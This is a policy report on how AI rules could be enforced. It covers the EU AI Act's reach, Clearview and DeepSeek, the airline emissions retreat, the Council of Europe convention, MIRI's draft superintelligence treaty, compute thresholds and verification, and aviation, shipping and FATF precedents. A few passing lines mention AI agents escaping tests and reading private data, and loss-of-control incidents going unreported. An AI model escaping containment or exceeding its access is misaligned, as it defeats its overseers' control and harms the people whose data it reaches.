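The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny, its experts worried that many incidents might go unreported and that leading developers' security was inadequate. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing a developer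 used. Without that ability, a small staff can read documents and ask questions but will struggle to detect a developer that lies.

### The fines Clearview AI did not pay

Stan (2026) emphasises in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. But a company with no European staff, property or customers can ignore a European fine with little risk.

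Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet without permission and built a facial recognition service that it sells mainly to police forces. Many of the photographs were of Europeans, whom EU data protection law covers even when the company using their data is based elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of about €96 million, including €5.2 million that France added because the company had not complied with its first decision.

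Clearview has not paid, as far as is publicly known. It responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so European regulators could not rely on a court in New York, where the company is based, to enforce the decision. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into holding the company's directors personally liable.

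Regulators had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden fined its own police in 2021 for using the service, and it warned other European police forces of the risk. American law had more effect on the company itself. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy statute by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

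Leading AI developers have much more to lose in Europe than Clearview did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers there, so the Commission could probably collect a fine from them. A developer that served only its home market, or only its own government, would be in Clearview's position.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is an intermediate case. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, although Italians were using the chatbot. The authority ordered it to stop processing their data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Users depended on Apple's and Google's stores to download the app, so its removal reduced DeepSeek's reach without any cooperation from China.

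### The retreat over airline emissions

A foreign government can also protect its companies by retaliating against the EU. From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on any flight to or from its airports. A flight from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole journey, including the part over the United States and the Atlantic. The Commission expected the requirement to add only a few euros to a typical ticket.

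American airlines challenged the law, and in December 2011 the Court of Justice upheld it. The Court reasoned that the EU could set conditions for using its airports, and that airlines that objected could choose not to fly there. The AI Act relies on the same principle of market access.

Winning in court did not help the EU much. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Airbus's parent company said that the Chinese government was holding up orders for European aircraft worth billions of dollars. India told its airlines not to comply. The US Congress passed a law, almost without opposition, that let the transport secretary bar American airlines from joining the scheme. In November 2012, before any foreign airline had to hand over permits for that year, the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe. The EU has since extended that exemption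 several times.

The Commission presented the suspension as a chance for governments to negotiate a worldwide scheme through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Governments agreed on one in 2016, but it was weaker than the EU's and only required airlines to offset growth in emissions above a baseline. The EU's threat probably helped bring about the negotiations. But the EU had been unable to enforce its own rule on companies whose governments were united against it, even though no major airline could afford to stop flying to Europe.

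When the EU charged foreign airlines for emissions, the airlines' governments objected partly because the charge covered emissions outside EU territory. An order about how a developer trains a model in Texas or Beijing would raise the same objection. A rule about which models the developer may sell in Europe is easier to defend because it resembles the safety rules that countries apply to imported goods.

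### American pressure over technology fines

The US government has opposed EU fines on technology companies more strongly since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies. In April the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. The White House called the fines economic extortion. Each fine was less than 0.2 percent of the company's annual turnover, although the law allowed up to 10 percent.

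In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, after reports that it had delayed the decision because of trade talks with Washington. Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a separate law on online content. The American trade office then named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States.

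The dispute continued in February 2026, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Commission of censoring Americans. When the enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect in August, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that they could worsen already tense relations with the large American AI companies.

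This pressure has not forced a retreat like the one in 2012, since the Commission kept imposing fines after the threats began. The pressure may have affected the size and timing of the fines, but that is harder to observe. The EU also postponed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software for selecting job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. American officials had criticised those rules, but so had many European companies and governments. The powers over general-purpose models, which matter most to the American developers, took effect on schedule.

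The US government may also find it harder to defend companies in a case about escaped AI agents than in one about app stores. According to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, demanded documents on 14 October from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The US government would therefore have some difficulty describing similar questions from the EU as an attack on American business.

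### What a developer would lose by leaving Europe

The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. A developer that left the EU market would lose their subscriptions and its larger contracts with companies that use its models in their products. It could also lose multinational customers, who usually prefer a supplier that can serve all their offices. Rivals would take over the business, and the developer might not easily win it back.

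In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Within a month OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and the authority allowed ChatGPT to return. That May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Meeting these requirements was cheap compared with the value of the market, so both episodes show only that developers will accept modest costs to stay.

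Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. Its European sales are €6 billion a year, of which €3 billion is left after the cost of serving those customers. If EU safety rules cost it €500 million a year, it will comply, because leaving would cost six times as much. The maximum fine of €1.2 billion would not justify leaving either. But if the Commission asked it to abandon a model expected to earn €10 billion a year elsewhere, the developer would do better to leave Europe. The value of the EU market to a company therefore limits what the EU can demand, though several large markets acting together could demand more.

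Developers can also stay in Europe but keep particular products out, which is cheaper than leaving. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next models for images and speech in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable, but it continued to run Facebook and Instagram there. A developer could similarly keep its most dangerous model out of Europe and use it at home, while still selling older models to Europeans.

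Withdrawing a model would also hurt the Europeans who use it. Companies that had built products on the model would have to replace it, possibly with something worse, while their competitors abroad could keep using it. In September 2026, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen set out plans for Europe to shape AI development, sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Developers know that the Commission might therefore hesitate to order a withdrawal.

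### What the Act cannot reach

An American developer that trained a model in the United States, used it only there and never offered it to Europeans would probably have no obligations to the EU. Pistillo describes a possible exception for a developer that uses an internal AI system abroad to speed up its research and then shares the results with staff in Europe. The EU's AI Act might apply because it covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. The developer could avoid this by not sharing the results with its European offices.

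The Commission would also struggle with models that anyone can download. Several developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them. The Commission could ask such a developer to withdraw a model, but it could not remove copies people had already made.

The Act excludes AI systems that governments or private companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog). A developer that sells the same model to businesses and to an army still has to follow the Act for its civilian business, but it could build a separate version for the army that the Commission would have no power to inspect. The boundary is unclear in practice because national security overlaps with ordinary policing, which the Act covers.

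The EU AI Act excludes military and defence uses. Its drafters gave two reasons in the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a "more appropriate legal framework" for defence. The EU has therefore left the control of military AI to treaties between states.

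## Enforcement terms in existing and proposed AI agreements

The first legally binding treaty on AI also excludes defence, and in late October 2026 it still needed four more ratifications to take effect. Researchers have drafted a much stricter agreement, and governments signed declarations and discussed new institutions in the autumn of 2026. Five questions help to compare these agreements and proposals: whom does each one bind, who would detect a breach, who decides whether there was one, what happens then, and can a party leave?

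### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that join commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention does not limit the size of training runs or require developers to hold a licence.

In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

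The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but has not ratified. China took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot join until the convention is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite it.

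The convention binds governments and places no direct duties on companies. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The European Commission read the text the same way when it proposed that the EU join, according to EU Monitor. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

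The Council of Europe's AI treaty is what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because a government may not have to change anything to comply. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, notes that parties can rely on existing laws and non-binding measures. A state could therefore point to voluntary guidelines for its AI companies.

According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, called on governments to apply the convention fully to companies and proposed limits on governments' freedom to invoke national security. The final text still lets governments choose how to deal with companies. It also exempts activities that protect national security, provided they respect international law, and excludes national defence entirely.

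Research and development before a system's release is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception to the exemption is wider than the one in the AI Act and might cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and reads people's private data.

Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, governments would supply most of the evidence about their own compliance. Each must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. There are no international inspectors. A conference of the parties can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but no court has the power to decide them, so the parties must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The conference can restrict a state's participation if the Council has cut ties with that state for seriously violating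 the Council's founding principles, but not simply for breaking the convention. A party can leave without giving a reason, on about three months' notice.

The convention would be easier to enforce inside the EU. Under the EU treaties, an international agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states. Once the convention is in force, the Commission could take a member state such as France to the Court of Justice for breaching it, at least in matters that EU law covers, and could eventually ask for a fine. Nobody could bring such a case against a country outside the EU, such as Norway or the United States.

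### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter treaty. It would stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI much more capable than humans, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and fear that such AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement. Their draft is still useful because it sets out enforcement terms in detail, while the official proposals of autumn 2026 mostly leave them open.

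Parties would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval, but smaller ones would not.

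The approval procedure resembles the hypothetical licensing rule, except that foreign inspectors would have to agree. The developer's government would report the planned training run and give access to the run's code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. A French company training a medium-sized model in Lyon would therefore need consent from both American and Chinese inspectors.

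To prevent secret training, parties would have 120 days to bring every large group of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The time they would need to reach each limit is:

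10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with a small, unmonitored group of chips could take a week to reach the level that requires approval, but would need two years to reach the level that is banned.

Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make advanced AI cheaper to develop, and requires each government to penalise researchers and organisations that break the ban.

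A new technical body would coordinate inspections, but much of the evidence would come from national intelligence agencies. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against them. This would give people outside government a part in enforcement, as EU law does, but whistleblowers could only supply information, while companies in the EU can sue.

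The procedure would be much faster than the EU's. A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself, compared with the two months the European Commission usually allows. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask for an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the order.

An Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and it would act by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and probably also a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States used its Security Council veto in much the same way after it lost to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice.

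MIRI avoided this problem in an earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that draft, a council of 15 countries could order an inspection by majority vote. The United States and China would probably find that harder to accept, since other governments could outvote them. The November 2025 text instead gives the two countries control over everyone else, including the power to amend the agreement for all parties without the others' consent.

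### From sanctions to force

If the Council found a breach, it could impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions" or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", the seizure of chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

Under Article XII, a party could act without waiting for the Council. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to, the party "may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate" to prevent it. The evidence need not show that superintelligence is close, because under Article II, unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

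Under the draft, Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort", normally after milder steps: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a party could skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large training run may take only weeks, so a government could often claim that it had no time for sanctions.

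The acting party would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate if the action met these conditions. The Council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably block criticism of its own conduct.

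A treaty probably could not make such attacks lawful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Lawyers dispute whether a state can consent in advance to the use of force on its own territory, and the draft also covers countries that never joined. One of its precedents is the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which many international lawyers considered illegal. The threat of force would also be much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

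Like the Montreal Protocol, the draft penalises countries that stay out. Parties would stop exporting AI chips and chip-making equipment to them. A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". During that year, it would have to send its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. It could still face Protective Actions after it left.

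These terms address the problem that arose when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its reactor and plutonium. But a government determined to leave might also refuse to hand over its chips. The other parties would then have to choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Pressure for an international agreement grew during 2026, partly from inside the industry. In July, employees of several leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

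On 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of at least 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. They asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes the main proposal, that UN members should "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reached certain levels of ability. The statement creates no legal duty, and a government could follow this proposal merely by discussing it.

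President Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A year earlier, one of his advisers had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level Security Council meeting on AI held the next day. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs a UN scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

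Amodei's example would be easy for governments to accept because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, but that treaty has no inspectors. A new rule on AI would therefore add the most if it included a way to check compliance. Amodei also called for systems that would let states evaluate and verify advanced models.

Canada has proposed a permanent "technology stability" board, which does not yet exist and so binds nobody. Prime Minister Mark Carney has discussed it with other leaders, and on 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that governments needed to set it up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

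The new board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Governments created it after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate the regulation of banks and markets. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members carry out its standards through their own laws. If the new board worked the same way, an American developer would have to follow its standards only if the United States adopted them. This approach can be effective when governments want common rules. For example, the Basel III banking standards became binding only when the EU and others wrote them into law.

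On 9 November 2026, six days after the US midterm elections, the leaders of France, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Canada and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, together with ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the first list of signatories. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

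OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the declaration. Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the first list of signatories, although by Stanford HAI's count those four released more notable models in 2025 than OpenAI and Anthropic did. The American and Chinese governments were not on it either, though the declaration remains open to new signatories.

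The Paris Call is a political declaration, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no treaty. The developers' signatures may still have some legal effect under national law. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised independent evaluation and then avoided it. But the promises are probably too general for enforcement to be much of a threat. They also leave national authorities to set the standards, so a developer in a country with weak standards would have little to comply with.

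Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The main American obstacle to a treaty remains, because the president still decides whether to negotiate and ratify one, and two-thirds of the Senate must still consent.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly than through the UN. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.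 The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

China has also supported new international bodies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But supporting cooperation is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, and the proposed organisation was not designed to punish states.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

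An oral promise can bind a state in international law. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given in conversation. But that court had a written record of the minister's words, which showed what Norway had promised. The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are too vague to establish a legal duty, let alone a way to enforce one.

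The table compares five agreements and statements that have a text or a public account. Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty that governments have signed, and its main duties will not apply until it takes effect.

| | Who is bound? | Who detects a breach? | Who decides? | What follows? | Can a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU, once it is in force | Each party, through its own reports and oversight body | The parties, by negotiation | Recommendations | Yes, on about three months' notice |
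| MIRI draft | States that join, if governments ever adopt it | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or force | Yes, on 12 months' notice and after giving up its large groups of chips |
| UN joint statement | Nobody | Possibly a future institution | Nobody yet | No penalty | Nothing to leave |
| Paris Call | Nobody legally; signatories make a political promise | Evaluators and national authorities | National authorities | Only what national law provides | Yes, at any time |
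| US-China talks | Nobody, on the public record | Each government, by its own means | Each government for itself | No agreed penalty | Nothing to leave |

### What inspectors could detect

The more chips a violator uses, the more easily others would notice the breach. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. To find smaller groups of chips, inspectors would need help from the country's own authorities, which could examine sales records, interview technicians and require owners to register their chips. A government that was cheating would not provide that help honestly.

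A strict limit on training is therefore harder to verify than a loose one. The next table estimates how long different-sized groups of chips would take to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations and a limit a hundred times higher. It again assumes about 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip each second.

| Number of H100 chips | Could others find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
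| 1,000 | Only with local help | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the lower limit in less than two weeks, but would need about three years to exceed the higher one. To exceed the higher limit sooner, it would need a data centre that others could probably find. But the higher limit would permit much more capable models. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower one because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

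Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one, and the draft allows running existing models. Scher and colleagues think that, for now, reliable checks require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. Governments could start these inspections without new technology, but doing so would expose companies' secrets to foreigners.

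Security features built into the chips could eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which estimated that features that could resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they apply the same estimate from that date.

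Manufacturers would then have to put these features into new chips, which might take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead modify existing chips in one or two years, if governments already knew where those chips were. On these figures, a mature system would be three to nine years away.

Research would be harder to monitor than chips. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential to building the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview many of these people and notice if a large number left to join a secret project, but they would probably miss a handful of researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers. If such a group found a way to train powerful models with far fewer chips, the limits on chips would become much less effective.

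The incident reports and published evaluations that governments discussed in autumn 2026 could start soonest because they need no new hardware. But both depend on what developers disclose, so they would help most with companies already willing to cooperate.

Detection also does not stop a government that is prepared to cheat openly. It could expel the inspectors and start training with the chips in its declared facilities. With 100,000 chips, it would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. The model at that point would not have to be larger than many that existed in 2025, so the greater danger would come from the weeks of training that could follow. Other governments would have those weeks to stop it.

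## What the EU comparison implies for a global AI agreement

Governments might have only weeks to respond to an open breach, and the EU's experience suggests that they would struggle to stop it. The argument runs as follows:

1. States are ordinarily hard to compel.
2. The EU compels its member states through national courts, fines and money.
3. Those tools depend on conditions that most states lack.
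4. A global AI agreement would depend on states outside the EU, above all the United States and China.
5. Enforcement of such an agreement will therefore be weak, unless governments find other means.

The conclusion is only about enforcement. States might still keep a weakly enforced agreement because it suits them.

### Objections to the first three premises

Even the strongest states sometimes give way to outside pressure. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. It chose products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election, such as oranges from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling.

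But the steel tariffs were worth little to the United States as a whole, and American manufacturers that used steel wanted them gone. The first premise is therefore too broad. States are hard to compel when they are powerful and care a great deal about what the rule forbids. An American or Chinese government that allowed a large unlicensed training run would probably meet both conditions.

It is also reasonable to doubt that the EU really compels anyone, since Hungary kept its asylum policy despite heavy fines, although most governments give in much earlier. But if the EU can only make defiance more expensive for a determined government, a global agreement with weaker enforcement tools will do worse.

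The third premise faces a better objection, because some of the EU's tools work outside the EU. More than 170 states, including the United States and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. Investment treaties let foreign companies claim compensation from governments, and a company with an unpaid award can ask courts in other countries to seize the government's commercial property. An AI treaty could similarly let a licensed developer claim compensation from a state that allowed a rival to train without a licence.

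These arrangements work for claimants who know they have lost money and can show how much. A developer might never learn of a rival's secret training run, and compensation would not stop it. National courts would also be least dependable in China and the United States, where they would matter most. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the US Congress can override a treaty with a later statute.

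### Whether a small group of states would be enough

A global AI agreement may be less difficult than it appears, because it may depend on only a few states. Most leading developers are in the United States or China. The supply of chips is also concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines needed to print their finest features. Half a dozen governments could therefore control almost all large training runs.

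A small group would be easier to assemble and monitor, but it would have to include the two governments that are hardest to compel. It would therefore face a smaller version of much the same enforcement problem.

Other countries do have some power. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call them "deployer states" because their businesses adapt and use models that others develop. A deployer state can regulate its own businesses fairly easily. It has many of these businesses, so none is too important to punish, and those that obey the rules have a reason to sue competitors that do not.

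Hacker and colleagues concede that foreign developers are much harder to reach. They advise deployer states to work together in international standards bodies, where each country usually has one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that meets recognised standards of this kind is presumed to comply with the Act. Such standards could influence how developers build the models they sell abroad, but not models that an American or Chinese developer uses only at home.

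Many of these countries may also not want strict rules. The London think tank Chatham House observes that middle powers have become less eager to regulate because they worry about losing access to the best models.

### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license its own developers. The organization would audit each national regulator, checking that the country had passed the required laws and could enforce them. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

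The suggested standards resemble the hypothetical licensing rule from the beginning of this report. A country would have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, companies that train large models, and models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. Developers would describe their data, chips and training methods to the regulator in advance. Data centres would account for the chips they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Military and intelligence systems built under a state's direct authority would be exempt.

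Participating countries would enforce the agreement by banning products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country must write these bans into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this version the penalty would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law.

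Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. Some governments might use inspections to learn about a rival's technology. One possible concession is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

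The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but leaves penalties to individual governments. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law, and the FAA lifted the restriction in September 2023.

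Importing countries can also act against American products. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day. The FAA still considered the aircraft safe at that point, but grounded it on 13 March. Chinese airlines did not fly it commercially again until 2023. China and the EU did not need American consent because they controlled their own airspace. However, the crashes had killed 346 people and airlines could use other aircraft. Governments would find it harder to reject a popular AI model that had done no visible harm.

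Shipping has a similar system. The country whose flag a ship flies is mainly responsible for the ship's safety, but some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee and supervise them poorly. Ports therefore also inspect visiting ships, a practice called port state control. In the Paris MoU, an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, members carry out about 18,000 inspections a year, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. In 2025 they detained ships in 4.18 percent of inspections and banned 19 ships, up from 15 the year before, according to Paris MoU (2026).

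The members pool their findings in a ranking of flags, which helps them decide which ships to treat as high-risk. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* counts 40 flags on the current white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the blacklist. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts Cameroon last, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections over three years. No major power is on the blacklist. That may only be because their fleets are better run, but it means the ranking offers little evidence about penalising a major power.

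Port inspections do little harm to the inspecting country because they stop one ship without disrupting other trade. Regulators could treat AI models the same way, but models would be harder to inspect. A ship has to enter port, where an inspector can see a faulty fire door, but a model can arrive over the internet. Testing a model shows what it can do but doesn't reliably show how much computing power its developer used.

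The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, comes closest to certifying countries. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out agreed reforms. It also keeps a blacklist of countries against which it calls for stronger measures. In October 2026 these were Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Banks treat business with listed countries as riskier, so a listing can be expensive even if no government imposes sanctions.

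The United States has long struggled to meet a FATF standard that requires countries to know who really owns the companies registered in their territory. *Remember to Do Your Laundry* (2026) notes that FATF found it noncompliant in 2006 and again in 2016. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records that FATF raised the rating to "largely compliant" in March 2024.

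The improvement did not last. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The original rule would have covered about 32 million companies. The new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). On 1 December 2026 FATF published an evaluation that rated American ownership transparency "low". It gave the United States three years to complete a list of reforms, but did not put it on the grey list.

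FATF may have spared the United States for reasons other than its size, since the country scored well on nine of the eleven outcomes that FATF measures. But the case shows that one administration can undo a reform that took years to achieve, with few immediate consequences. Russia, another large state, has also avoided blacklisting, the harshest penalty, although FATF suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

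### An American breach under certification

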